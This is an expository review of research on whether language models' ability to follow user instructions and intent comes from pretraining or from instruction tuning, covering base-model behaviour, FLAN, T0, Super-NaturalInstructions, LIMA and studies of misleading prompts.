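# Whether the Ability to Follow a User's Intent Comes from Pretraining or from Instruction Tuning

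## What a base model does with a request, and what the dispute is about

A large language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and computes, for every token (a word or a piece of a word), how likely that token is to come next. A chat system produces an answer by picking a likely token, appending it to the text and running the model again. Developers train such a model in stages. In pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage, the model learns to predict the text of a very large corpus. In the later stages, called post-training, developers train it to answer requests. Researchers disagree about which of these gives a model the ability to do what a person asks and means. The answer helps predict how much tuning data a developer needs and how a model will behave after someone has adapted it to a single narrow job.

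### The training stages

During pretraining the model computes a probability for each token in the corpus from the tokens before it, and the training procedure adjusts the model's weights (the numbers inside the network) so as to lower the loss

$$-\sum_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}).$$

Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. The loss is small when the model gave a high probability to the token that came next. Nothing in the formula refers to a request or to a person who wants something. Spelling, facts, the layout of a recipe and the usual course of a forum thread all help to predict text, so a model can learn all of them during pretraining. OpenAI pretrained GPT-3, the 175-billion-weight model it presented in 2020, on 300 billion tokens, according to the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021). A model that has only been pretrained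 is called a base model.

Instruction tuning continues the training on pairs of an instruction and a good response. Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, define its loss as an average over $k$ such pairs. With $q_i$ for the $i$-th instruction and $a_i$ for its response, it is

$$-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i} \log p_\theta(a_i \mid q_i).$$

Instruction tuning still trains the model to predict text, but the text differs from that used in pretraining, and only the response counts towards the loss. Developers usually also add markers that show where the request ends and the response begins.

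Preference tuning trains a model using judgments of which response is better. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) established the standard version, in which hired labelers rank several responses to the same request. A second network, the reward model, learns to give the preferred response $y_w$ a higher score than the rejected one $y_l$ by minimising $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$, where $x$ is the request, $r$ is the score and $\sigma$ turns the difference in scores into a probability. Reinforcement learning then shifts the language model towards responses that score well, with a penalty for moving too far from the instruction-tuned version. The resulting models are called InstructGPT.

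Pretraining is far larger than instruction tuning. *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (Wei, Bosma et al., 2021) reports that FLAN, an early instruction-tuned model from Google, was pretrained on a corpus of 2.49 trillion tokens and then tuned for 30,000 steps of 8,192 tokens each. The tuning therefore used about 246 million tokens, roughly one ten-thousandth of the corpus. OpenAI's announcement of InstructGPT, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), puts the model's tuning at under 2% of the compute and data of pretraining. A short tuning run can still change behaviour a great deal, so this difference in size settles little by itself, though it is much of the reason people find it intuitive that the ability must come from pretraining.

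### One request, several continuations

Hewitt and colleagues give the example of a user who types only "Give me a recipe for tiramisu". They say a tuned model should not respond with "Give me a recipe for cake". That continuation is reasonable for a base model, because on the web such a line may well appear in a list of similar lines, where the most probable next line is another request.

*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) describes four ways base models respond to a question: repeating it, producing extra questions, adding context to it, or answering it in a way people do not like. Given the tiramisu request, a base model might repeat the sentence or go on to ask for panna cotta. It might continue in the voice of a forum poster who has eight guests on Saturday and has never made the dish. Or it might begin a recipe, leave out the quantities and switch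 to some other text. A tuned model would typically list the ingredients, give the steps and stop.

OpenAI published GPT-3's and InstructGPT's responses to a prompt that asked for an explanation of the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences. GPT-3 produced four more requests, for explanations of gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution, while InstructGPT began its reply with "People went to the moon". Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, explained in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that GPT-3 continues the prompt as if it were text "on a random webpage".

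OpenAI picked that sample, so it doesn't show how common the failure is. Hewitt and colleagues compared responses from a later base model, Llama-2-7B, with those from the same model after instruction tuning. Another language model judged the responses and chose the base model's 2.4% of the time.

A base model does much better when the prompt includes examples. If two or three requests for desserts, each followed by its recipe, come before the tiramisu request, the most likely continuation is a recipe. This is called in-context learning, in which examples in the prompt change the model's output without changing its weights. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested this in three settings in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-3. A zero-shot prompt contains only a description of the task, a one-shot prompt adds one worked example, and a few-shot prompt adds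 as many as fit, typically 10 to 100. On TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, GPT-3 answered 64.3% correctly zero-shot, 68.0% one-shot and 71.2% few-shot. Brown and colleagues deliberately left open whether the model learns a new task from the examples or recognises a pattern from pretraining. Much of the later dispute is about a version of this question that concerns tuning data instead of examples in the prompt.

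### Following an instruction and following an intent

Instruction following means doing what a request states, while intent following means doing what the requester wants, including whatever the request leaves unsaid or unclear. If someone asks for a tiramisu recipe, one that serves forty fulfils the request as stated but is probably of no use to them. Brown and colleagues call the zero-shot setting "unfairly hard" in some cases because requests can leave such details open. Their example is a request for "a table of world records for the 200m dash", which doesn't specify the table's format or contents.

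Ouyang and colleagues set out to train a model to follow both explicit intentions, including following instructions, and implicit ones, including that the answer be truthful and free of bias and harm. Their labelers had to infer what the writer of each prompt wanted and skip prompts whose task was very unclear. But the labelers hadn't written the prompts, and the researchers acknowledge that the writers may have had something different in mind. The experiment therefore captures a stranger's best guess at the user's intent, from the prompt alone. That guess is a reasonable stand-in for the user's intent in most requests, but a poor one when the wording doesn't match what the user meant.

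### The two claims

One side claims that tuning teaches models to follow instructions. Wei and colleagues say that a model trained on many tasks described in words will learn to follow instructions, even for tasks it has not seen. The evidence for this side is that models improve after tuning, most importantly on kinds of task that the tuning data left out. Ouyang and colleagues add that making models bigger "does not inherently make them better at following a user's intent".

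The opposing view is that the ability is already present after pretraining and tuning only brings it out. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) presents the best-known form of this view, the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that knowledge and capabilities come almost entirely from pretraining, while tuning teaches a format for interacting with users. The evidence for this view is how little tuning is needed, which in *LIMA* was 1,000 examples.

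Both sides can accept that the base models in these experiments handle bare requests badly and that tuned ones handle them well. They disagree about what tuning changed. The two sides don't correspond neatly to research groups. InstructGPT is often cited as evidence for the power of tuning, yet OpenAI suggests in its post on the model that the procedure "unlocks" capabilities that GPT-3 already had but that were hard to reach with prompts.

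### Four meanings of "it comes from pretraining"

Much of the disagreement is over what it means to say that the ability comes from pretraining. It can mean that the base model has the knowledge a good answer draws on, both facts and skills, such as what goes into a tiramisu and in what order. Lin and colleagues tested something close to this. They took answers from tuned models and checked what the base model would have written next at each token. The words that carried the facts were mostly the base model's top prediction too. This is a modest claim, because a printed cookbook also contains knowledge in this sense.

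A stronger claim is that the base model can tell a fitting response from an unfitting one, in the sense that it gives the fitting one a higher probability. Hewitt and colleagues paired each instruction with its own response and with a good response to some other instruction, and compared

$$p_\theta(\text{response} \mid \text{instruction}) \quad\text{with}\quad p_\theta(\text{response}' \mid \text{instruction}).$$

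Base Llama-2-7B ranked the right response higher in 80.4% of cases, compared with 77.4% for its instruction-tuned version and 50% for random guessing. However, the probabilities of both responses can be very small. A model may rank the tiramisu recipe far above a poem about autumn and still never write the recipe, because it is more likely to write another request than either one.

The claim can also be about elicitation, which means bringing out behaviour that the model can produce but does not produce by default. On this reading, a prompt or a little training is enough. LIMA's 1,000 examples are evidence for this, as is the prompt of Lin and colleagues, which gets respectable answers from base models with three worked examples and some general guidance. But a thousand carefully written answers contain a fair amount of information, and nobody has a principled threshold for when training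 starts to teach new behaviour rather than elicit it. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) propose measuring the information in bits, as the length of the shortest program that gets a model to a chosen score on a task, but they also decline to set a threshold for what counts as "superficial".

Finally, someone might mean that a base model follows instructions by default, given only the request. This is plainly false as a general description of the base models that Hewitt and colleagues tested.

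Evidence for one of these claims may have no bearing on another, or may coexist with evidence against it. The 80.4% and the 2.4% come from the same base model. The token-by-token comparison supports the claim about knowledge but provides little evidence about default behaviour, since at every point the base model had the beginning of a tuned model's answer in front of it. Improvement on unseen tasks after tuning shows that tuning changed what the model does by default, but not whether the model already had the ability before tuning.

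The word "pretraining" adds a further complication. Hewitt and colleagues remark that developers increasingly put instruction data into pretraining itself, often in a late phase on selected text, now called midtraining. If a base model has already seen thousands of requests with their answers, its ability comes from pretraining only in the sense that this data is counted as part of pretraining. To guard against this, Hewitt and colleagues repeated their experiments on OLMo-7B-Feb2024, a weaker model whose makers had not intentionally included such data. The results were similar, with the judge preferring the base version 4.7% of the time.

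### How researchers measure the ability

Accuracy on held-out tasks is the share of correct answers on a kind of task that the tuning data did not contain. Wei and colleagues count a dataset as held out only if tuning included no dataset from any task group it belongs to. Overlap with a reference answer measures how many words a response shares with an answer fixed in advance, as the F1 scores in the GPT-3 paper do. Win rate is the share of head-to-head comparisons in which a judge prefers one model's response to another's, so 50% means the two models are tied. AlpacaEval, a common test of this type, uses a strong language model as the judge. *RainbowPO* (2024) describes a length-controlled version that estimates what the judge would have preferred had both responses been equally long. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) presents IFEval,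 a set of about 500 prompts with 25 types of constraints that a program can check, such as a minimum of 400 words.

These tests measure different things. A response can satisfy every constraint in IFEval and still be dull or wrong, and a judge can prefer a response that ignored the word limit.

### From 2020 to 2026

GPT-3 showed in May 2020 that a base model could perform many tasks from a prompt, but it often did much worse when the prompt only described the task than when it included examples. In September 2021, FLAN narrowed that gap by tuning a model on more than 60 datasets phrased as instructions. T0 took a similar approach within weeks, and Super-NaturalInstructions extended it to over 1,600 tasks in 2022. InstructGPT, also in 2022, replaced academic tasks with requests submitted by OpenAI's customers. After ChatGPT was released that November, work on tuning data shifted towards what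 users want from a chatbot.

Up to this point, most of the evidence favoured tuning, and more of it. LIMA challenged this in May 2023 by tuning a model on only 1,000 examples. In December, Lin and colleagues used a prompt instead of any tuning. In 2024, Hewitt and colleagues tuned models on responses without the requests, or on a narrow task such as writing poems, and the models began to follow instructions in general.

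Raghavendra and colleagues in 2024, and Lambert in 2025, pointed out that performance on many tasks keeps rising through a great deal of further tuning, and concluded that the superficial alignment hypothesis is incomplete. Vergara-Browne and colleagues replied in February 2026 that the hypothesis had never defined "knowledge" or "capabilities", so each side could interpret it to suit its results. Their own experiments, on models from 2025, found that pretraining first makes strong performance possible, but achieving it can take a program of megabytes or even gigabytes. Post-training shortens that program by several orders of magnitude.

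How much tuning data a model needs is also still an open question. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (April 2026) compares small, carefully selected tuning sets with the full dataset. The selected sets improve results on benchmarks of knowledge and answer quality, but the full dataset still does better on IFEval. This suggests that obeying precise constraints depends more on the range of the examples than on the quality of each one.

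## FLAN and tuning on many tasks described in words

Google's FLAN was the first instruction-tuning experiment at the scale of GPT-3, and later researchers have often copied its design or disputed its findings. Wei and colleagues tested whether a model tuned on many tasks, each described in ordinary words, could then carry out a kind of task left out of the tuning. Success would mean that the tuning had taught the model something more general than those particular tasks.

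### The design

The researchers collected 62 public datasets and sorted them into twelve clusters by type of task. The clusters include translation, summarisation and natural language inference, in which the model judges whether one sentence follows from another.

FLAN uses ten handwritten templates for each dataset to turn raw records into requests. For example, an inference record consists of two sentences and a label, and one template places the sentences before the question "Does the premise entail the hypothesis?" Up to three of the ten templates reverse the task, for instance by requesting a film review that expresses a given opinion instead of the opinion that a given review expresses. When only a few answers are possible, the request ends with a list of them.

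The base model, LaMDA-PT, has 137 billion weights and was pretrained on web pages, computer code, dialogue and Wikipedia. The team tuned it on at most 30,000 examples from each dataset, mixed together, with a randomly chosen template for each example. The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) gives the total as around a million instruction-response pairs.

Some earlier studies had called a task unseen if the tuning data left out the test dataset. That is a weak requirement, because a model tuned on one inference dataset and tested on another is given new sentences but the same question and possible answers. A good score may show only that the model has learned inference. Wei and colleagues left out the whole cluster that the test dataset belonged to. To test inference, they tuned a model on the other clusters and also dropped the paraphrase datasets, because judging whether two sentences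 mean the same thing is so close to judging whether one follows from the other. Testing translation required a separately tuned model, so "FLAN" names a set of models, one for each cluster under test.

The rule has two weaknesses. Sorting tasks into clusters is partly subjective, as the researchers acknowledge. The rule also keeps the tested task out of the tuning data without keeping out its format. A model tuned on sentiment analysis has already seen thousands of requests that end in a list of permitted answers, and the inference requests in the test end the same way.

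### What tuning improved

Zero-shot FLAN beat zero-shot GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets and few-shot GPT-3 on ten. For these counts, the researchers used whichever template had scored best on a separate set of labelled examples, so the test was slightly easier than a strict zero-shot one.

GPT-3 had different pretraining data, so comparing FLAN with its base model, LaMDA-PT, shows more about what tuning did. LaMDA-PT could hardly use FLAN's instructions. Given the sentence "The dog runs." and a request to translate it into French, it continued with "The dog runs after the cat". It scored near zero on most tasks that required it to write text. Wei and colleagues therefore gave it the prompts from the GPT-3 paper, which imitate text that might appear in pretraining data, and tested it without examples and with up to ten.

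On translation and quiz questions, tuning improved the base model's scores about as much as adding five or ten examples to the prompt did. Translation was measured with BLEU, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by its overlap with a reference. Averaged over the six language directions in the test, the base model, LaMDA-PT, scored 10.0 without examples and 31.7 with five, while FLAN scored 31.0 without any. On one version of the TriviaQA quiz questions, LaMDA-PT answered 18.4% correctly without examples and 55.1% with ten, while FLAN answered 55.0% correctly from the instruction alone.

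The results were different for inference. On the first round of ANLI, a set of inference problems written to be hard for models, guessing gives 33.3%. LaMDA-PT scored 39.6% without examples and 39.0% with five, while FLAN averaged 47.7%. Since examples in the prompt did not help LaMDA-PT, FLAN's gain is harder to explain as a substitute for them. A better prompt might have helped LaMDA-PT, because the researchers did not adapt GPT-3's prompts to it.

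Tuning usually did not help when the test was already phrased as text to complete. On seven such tasks, which cover common sense and working out what a pronoun refers to, FLAN beat the base model on only three. On HellaSwag, where the model picks the most plausible continuation of a passage, the score fell from 57.0% to 56.4%. Wei and colleagues conclude that instructions are largely redundant when the task matches what the model did in pretraining. This fits the view that tuning closes a gap between the form of a request and the form of pretraining text.

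FLAN also failed at some simple requests. It could not return the second word of a sentence, and when a user asked it to answer a question in Danish, it translated the question into Danish instead. Its instructions were mostly single sentences attached to academic tasks, so the experiment tested instruction following in a narrow sense and provides little evidence about following a user's intent.

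### More tasks, and the instructions taken away

Wei and colleagues next set aside inference, common sense and closed-book question answering (answering factual questions without a source text) as tests, and tuned models on one to seven of the remaining clusters. Average performance on the three test clusters rose with each added cluster except sentiment analysis, and had not levelled off at seven. They always added the clusters in the same order, so the result doesn't show which ones helped most.

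Adding datasets within each cluster also helped, and going from one per cluster to four improved the average by almost 10%. Adding templates per dataset made hardly any difference, so in this experiment the variety of tasks mattered much more than the variety of wording. This surprised the researchers, who had written ten templates per dataset to keep the model from fitting itself to one wording.

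These gains might have come from practice on many tasks rather than from the instructions. To check, the team tuned models on the same kind of data without instructions. In one version, the data contained only inputs and outputs, such as an English sentence followed by its French translation. In another, a label naming the task and dataset came before each input. The scores below are for task clusters left out of the tuning.

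| Prompt in tuning | Prompt in the test | Inference | Reading | Closed-book questions | Translation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Instruction | 56.2 | 77.4 | 56.6 | 30.7 | 55.2 |
| Input only | Instruction | 50.5 | 58.2 | 25.5 | 15.0 | 37.3 |
| Name label | Instruction | 52.8 | 63.0 | 44.8 | 25.9 | 46.6 |
| Name label | Name label | 60.2 | 64.9 | 40.8 | 21.9 | 47.0 |

This is the best evidence in the paper that models learn from the instructions themselves. All four rows involve practice on many tasks, yet the model tuned with instructions leads by at least eight points on average. The comparison with the last row is the fairest, because there the prompts in the test have the same form as those in tuning. (That row's high inference score owes a lot to one dataset with only 56 test examples.)

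The third row counts against the view that tuning on instructions creates the ability to follow them. During tuning, that model saw tasks marked only with name labels, and none of them was translation. Yet it scored 25.9 on translation when tested with ordinary instructions, compared with FLAN's 30.7. The base model did very poorly with such instructions. Tuning on labelled tasks apparently made the tuned model respond to a kind of sentence that was absent from its tuning data, so its understanding of those sentences probably came from pretraining.

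### The trouble with small models

Wei and colleagues repeated the experiment at five model sizes. Tuning clearly improved performance on held-out tasks at 68 and 137 billion weights, but worsened it at 8 billion, 2 billion and 422 million. They suggested that learning the roughly 40 tuning tasks uses up a small model's whole capacity, while a large model has room left to learn how to follow instructions in general.

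Textbooks such as *Deep Learning for Physicists* still teach this result, but it does not hold for small models in general. In *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021) found that similar tuning helped their T0 models from 3 billion weights up, and suggested a different kind of pretraining and more varied prompts as possible reasons. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) cites both results as an example of an ability that was first seen only in very large models and later appeared in a smaller one.

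Google followed FLAN with a much larger collection of tuning data, Flan 2022, and used it to make the Flan-T5 models. These are based on T5, a family of models in which one part of the network processes the request and another generates the answer. They come in five sizes, from 80 million to 11 billion weights (*Transformer models*, 2023). In *The Flan Collection*, Longpre, Hou and colleagues (2023) tuned all five sizes on random selections of tasks from the collection, increasing from 8 tasks to the full 1,836, and tested them on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects that was left out of the tuning data. Each doubling of the number of tasks raised scores by a roughly similar amount, though the smallest model's score peaked before it reached the full set.

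This makes the capacity explanation look doubtful. If 40 tasks use up the capacity of a model with 8 billion weights, a model with 250 million should not keep improving on new tasks as the number of training tasks grows to 1,836. But the two experiments differ in architecture, pretraining and test, so the comparison doesn't directly refute the explanation.

Longpre and colleagues also compared tuning datasets on the same base model. A T5 model with 3 billion weights scored 41.4% zero-shot on MMLU after tuning on the original 2021 FLAN data and 50.3% after tuning on the 2022 collection. Part of the difference came from reversed tasks, in which the model is given an answer and has to write the question. Without these tasks, the score fell to 41.7%, although performance on tasks included in the tuning did not change. Mixing in prompts that contained worked examples also raised the zero-shot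 score.

However, their definition of a held-out task is looser than FLAN's. The tuning collection contains multiple-choice school science exams, and MMLU consists of multiple-choice exams, so MMLU would probably not count as unseen under FLAN's 2021 cluster rule. Some of the improvement may therefore come from practice at exams.

The evidence on very small models is mixed. *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025) describes instruction tuning as effective for models with at least 77 million weights. *CLASS-IT* (2025), a study of small models trained on limited amounts of text, found that instruction tuning had some benefit when the models were trained further on a specific task, but the benefit was less obvious in zero-shot tests. Those tests mainly covered grammar and facts, though, so they provide little evidence about whether the models got better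 at following instructions.

### How each side can claim FLAN

The tuning run used 246 million tokens, about 0.01% of the 2.49 trillion in the pretraining corpus, and people who credit pretraining often start from this comparison. It probably understates the tuning, because the model seems not to have been trained on the whole corpus. *LaMDA* (2022), Google's paper on the model family, reports that pretraining the largest model took $3.55 \times 10^{23}$ operations. At the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token, that is enough for about 430 billion tokens, which raises the tuning share to nearly 0.06%. Wei and colleagues say that tuning took under 2% as many steps as pretraining, but the steps were not the same size.

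By any of these measures the tuning was short, but it still used a lot of text, equivalent to perhaps two thousand novels, all of it tasks with their answers. Someone who thinks the ability to follow intent comes from tuning can fairly argue that this is plenty to learn from.

The translation result is better evidence for pretraining than the ratio is. Wei and colleagues removed every translation dataset from the tuning data before testing translation, so FLAN's French must have come almost entirely from pretraining. The untuned model also reached the same level when given five examples. The size of the base model can matter more than tuning too. *Large Language Model Instruction Following* (2023) points out that an untuned model with 540 billion weights outperformed one with 8 billion that had been tuned on 1,836 tasks. *LLaMA* (2023), the paper on Meta's first LLaMA models, says that the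 largest base model could already follow basic instructions and that a very small amount of tuning improved it further.

The case for tuning rests on three results. By default, the base model continued the sentence about the dog instead of translating it. Adding examples to the prompt did not raise the ANLI scores, and removing the instructions lowered performance by eight points.

In another experiment that bears on both claims, Wei and colleagues kept each model's weights fixed and trained only a "soft prompt", a sequence of ten vectors placed in front of the input. On RTE, an inference dataset, the base model reached 52.4% when the soft prompt was trained on 32 examples and 82.0% when it was trained on the full dataset. FLAN, whose tuning had included no inference tasks, reached 83.0% with the 32 examples and 91.7% with the full dataset. So the base model could score well with only ten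 added vectors, but it needed far more data than FLAN to do so, and it still scored lower when both had the full dataset.

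## T0 and Super-NaturalInstructions, and whether tuned models read the wording

FLAN scored lower on new tasks when its tuning data lacked instructions, so the instructions contributed something. That result doesn't show that a tuned model does what an instruction states, because the model might use the instruction only as a general cue to answer and work out the task from the rest of the prompt. Two larger experiments along the same lines, T0 and Super-NaturalInstructions, strengthened the case for tuning on many tasks. Other researchers then tested how much of the wording such models used by giving them irrelevant, misleading or nearly empty instructions.

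### T0 and its prompt collection

In 2021, an influential explanation of zero-shot ability was that a model practices many tasks by learning to predict text. A model that learns to predict web forums, for instance, may also learn how answers follow from questions. *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* tests whether explicit training on many tasks can produce the same ability, and do so in a much smaller model. It came out of BigScience, a year-long open research project with participants from more than 250 institutions.

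The researchers started from the 11-billion-parameter T5. It had been pretrained to fill gaps in a trillion tokens of web text, so they used a version trained on another 100 billion tokens with ordinary next-token prediction. They sorted 62 datasets into twelve tasks and tuned the main model, T0, on 39 of them.

The organisers put out an open call for prompts, and 36 people from 24 institutions in eight countries contributed. Prompts had to be grammatical and clear to a fluent English speaker who had never seen the task, but the organisers encouraged variety. For example, one prompt for spotting duplicate questions is written in the voice of a Quora administrator who wants to know whether to merge two posts. The collection grew to 2,073 prompts for 177 datasets, nearly twelve per dataset on average.

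Sanh and colleagues held out four tasks entirely and tested a single model on all of them: natural language inference, coreference (working out what a pronoun refers to), sentence completion, and deciding whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Unlike the FLAN team, they kept paraphrase datasets in the tuning data. They argued that a paraphrase requires entailment in both directions, and reported that almost none of the entailment examples in two of their test datasets were also paraphrases.

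In the main tests, the researchers computed the probability T0 gave each permitted answer and counted the most probable one as its choice, so T0 did not have to write an answer. They also ran every prompt they had for a dataset and reported the median score instead of picking the best prompt.

T0 improved on its base model on all eleven held-out datasets and matched or exceeded GPT-3 on nine of them, with about one sixteenth as many weights. On RTE, which has two possible answers, the median score rose from 51.8% to 81.2%. On StoryCloze, which requires picking the right ending for a short story, it rose from 48.9% to 94.7%. T0 scored below GPT-3 on Winogrande and HellaSwag, which are close to plain text completion. Removing the instructions raised its HellaSwag score from 33.7% to 57.9%, in line with FLAN's results on such tasks.

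T0 also beat its base model on a set of unusual tasks from BIG-bench, a community benchmark, but the gains varied a lot. Accuracy rose from 31.0% to 55.4% on working out the order of objects from clues, but only from 50.0% to 51.8% on syllogisms.

### More wordings and more datasets

Sanh and colleagues also wanted a model less sensitive to how someone phrased a request. To test this, they tuned versions of T0 with different numbers of prompts per dataset, keeping the number of training steps the same. They then tuned T0+ and T0++ on 49 and 55 datasets, using all available prompts. The table gives median accuracy on the five inference datasets, which remained held out.

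| Test dataset | Base model | 1 prompt per dataset | 5.7 prompts | 8.0 prompts (T0) | T0+ (49 datasets) | T0++ (55 datasets) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANLI, round 1 | 32.9 | 40.1 | 43.2 | 44.7 | 45.8 | 49.8 |
| ANLI, round 2 | 32.9 | 38.2 | 38.6 | 39.4 | 41.1 | 44.5 |
| ANLI, round 3 | 33.8 | 39.3 | 38.6 | 42.4 | 41.2 | 46.4 |
| CB | 33.9 | 50.9 | 64.3 | 78.6 | 71.4 | 83.9 |
| RTE | 51.8 | 79.2 | 74.9 | 81.2 | 65.0 | 84.8 |

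A single prompt per dataset already produced much of the improvement. Increasing the number of prompts per dataset from one to an average of 5.7 raised median performance on eight of the eleven held-out datasets and narrowed the spread between good and bad wordings on seven. The final increase, to eight, added prompts that changed the task, such as requests to write a question for a given answer, and this also helped on most datasets. The FLAN paper had found almost no benefit from extra templates, and Sanh and colleagues suggest that their prompts helped because they were more varied.

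The effect of adding datasets is less clear. The paper reports that the median rose at every step, but its full results show some large falls from T0 to T0+, including one of sixteen points on RTE. T0++ still beat T0 on all five datasets. The spread between wordings narrowed on only one dataset from T0 to T0+ and on two from T0+ to T0++, so training on a wider range of tasks did not reliably make the model less sensitive to wording.

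The team also gave GPT-3 the ten RTE prompts they had used for T0. GPT-3 scored 58.8% with the prompt from the GPT-3 paper and roughly at chance with the other nine. On this dataset, the tuned model handled many phrasings that a far larger base model could not.

Sanh and colleagues take no position on why prompts help. They claim only that prompts are a practical format for training on many tasks at once, and they note that other researchers had questioned whether the meaning of a prompt matters.

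### Over 1,600 tasks with written definitions

T0's prompts average about 25 words, and FLAN's about eight. *SUPER-NATURALINSTRUCTIONS* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) used definitions averaging 57 words, meant to let an ordinary reader do the task without further help. Its 88 contributors assembled 1,616 tasks of 76 types in 55 languages. Each task comes with a definition, a few correct worked examples and, usually, some incorrect ones with explanations.

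The team set aside twelve task types for testing, which gave 119 English tasks and 35 in other languages. They also removed any training task that shared a source dataset with a test task, then tuned models, called Tk-Instruct, on the remaining 757 English tasks. Unlike T0, Tk-Instruct has to write out its answer. The team scored answers with ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both the answer and a reference answer.

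By default, the prompt contains the task definition and two worked examples, so the main results are not zero-shot. On the English tasks, the 11-billion-weight Tk-Instruct scored 62.0. The T5 model it was built on scored 30.2, GPT-3 45.0 and InstructGPT 52.1. A T5 model trained directly on the test tasks scored 74.3, which is a rough upper limit.

Tk-Instruct beat InstructGPT by ten points with a sixteenth of the weights, but the comparison favoured Tk-Instruct. It was trained on hundreds of tasks in exactly the same format as the test, while OpenAI had tuned InstructGPT on its customers' requests. ROUGE-L also tends to give a correct answer a lower score when a sentence of explanation surrounds it. On the other hand, OpenAI's data might have overlapped with the test tasks, which would have helped InstructGPT, and Wang and colleagues could not check this. InstructGPT scored 52.8 on the non-English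 tasks, but simply copying the answer from one of the worked examples scored 50.3, so InstructGPT's score is less informative than it seems.

T0 did poorly here, scoring 32.3 and barely beating the base model. Wang and colleagues suspect that their instructions were too different in style from T0's tuning data. T0 had performed steadily across ten phrasings of an inference question, but that evidently did not extend to a long definition followed by examples.

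The researchers then varied the number of training tasks. On a 3-billion-weight model, each doubling added a roughly constant amount to the score, up to 757 tasks. Increasing the model's size raised the score in much the same way, and more tasks could make up for a smaller model. A model with 770 million weights and 757 tasks scored 48.0, about the same as one with 3 billion weights and 128 tasks (48.4).

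Adding more examples of each task did little, and performance levelled off at 64 per task. A later team retuned the 770-million-parameter model with different training settings and still saw improvement at 200 per task, so the figure depends on how the model is trained. Even so, the variety of tasks clearly mattered more than the number of examples of each. The size of the gain from variety on other tasks suggests that tuning taught more than the tasks in the data. It may have taught the model to follow instructions, or to produce a wider range of answer formats.

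Wang and colleagues also tuned 3-billion-parameter models on one kind of prompt and tested them on other kinds. The scores below are for unseen English tasks.

| Prompt in tuning | Test: task label | Test: definition | Test: two examples | Test: definition and two examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task label | 21.2 | 33.3 | 23.0 | 33.7 |
| Definition | 17.3 | 45.0 | 36.4 | 46.4 |
| Two examples | 12.7 | 22.4 | 49.3 | 52.3 |
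| Definition and two examples | 12.4 | 42.1 | 49.0 | 54.3 |

A model tuned and tested with definitions scored 45.0, more than twice the 21.2 of a model tuned and tested with only a short label giving the dataset's name and task category. But the label-trained model gained twelve points when the test prompt contained a definition, although its tuning data had none. Its ability to use the definition most likely comes from pretraining, as with the similar result for FLAN. A model tuned only on worked examples did well when the test prompt also had examples, but scored 22.4 when the prompt had only a definition.

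### Irrelevant and misleading prompts

Albert Webson, a joint first author of the T0 paper, had also been studying whether the meaning of a prompt matters. In *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, Webson and Pavlick (2021) reasoned that someone who understands instructions should do better with good instructions than with misleading ones, irrelevant text or no instructions.

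They wrote more than 30 templates for inference. The instructive templates include "Are we justified in saying that", followed by the second of the two sentences. Moderately misleading templates pose a related question, such as whether the second sentence paraphrases the first. Extremely misleading ones pose an unrelated question, such as whether the text is sports news. Irrelevant templates add a stray remark, such as a warning not to overboil bonito flakes. Templates in the last group contain only the two sentences.

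In most of the experiments, the models received 4 to 256 labelled examples, either as training data or, for GPT-3, in the prompt. Every model tested, from 235 million weights up to GPT-3's 175 billion, learned about as fast with irrelevant templates as with instructive ones. Most did much worse with no template text. Misleading templates hurt some models and not others, with no consistent pattern.

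These results alone are not fully convincing, because labelled examples can override an instruction. In one set of 30 training examples, Webson and Pavlick counted 17 cases of entailment and a single paraphrase. A good learner instructed to identify paraphrases would soon follow the labels instead, because they don't fit the instruction. This is partly why Webson and Pavlick looked at the speed of learning, since a wrong instruction should at least slow the learner down.

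The zero-shot tests are cleaner. Of the models tested, only the T0 family scored well above chance without examples. The 3-billion-parameter T0 did as well with misleading or irrelevant templates as with instructive ones. The 11-billion version did significantly worse with irrelevant and extremely misleading templates, and T0++, which is the same size but was tuned on more datasets, did worse with every kind of bad template. The models therefore became more sensitive to meaning with greater size and more tuning, which is some evidence that tuning can teach a model to use the wording.

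Yet T0++ still got many answers right when the prompt didn't describe the task. When the prompt contained the question "Is that grammatically correct?", it scored 78% on RTE, the same as with a proper instruction. Every sentence in RTE is grammatical, so a model that answered that question would have said yes every time and scored 52.7%. When the prompt instead contained a remark about being glad that Middle English lost most of its inflections, T0++ scored 72%.

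Sanh and colleagues wanted T0's accuracy to hold steady when the wording changed, which is desirable when the request stays the same. Webson and Pavlick point out that accuracy also held steady when the request itself changed, and they call the model "too robust". Tuning even seems to have weakened some distinctions between instructive and misleading templates. Given 16 examples, the untuned 11-billion-weight T5 did significantly better with instructive templates than with either kind of misleading template, whereas T0 and T0++ each showed a significant difference for only one of the two kinds.

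Orlanski (2022), in *Evaluating Prompts Across Multiple Choice Tasks In a Zero-Shot Setting*, found something similar. He collected 95 prompts written for 20 tasks and tested them on eight datasets with the 3-billion-weight version of T0. On seven of the eight, the best prompts were written for a different task. On RTE, prompts written for the task had a median accuracy of 61.4%, while prompts for maths word problems reached 73.3%. However, he had to add a few words about the new task to the borrowed prompts, and scores on several of the datasets were close to guessing. Prompts that listed the possible answers tended to rank higher than those that did not.

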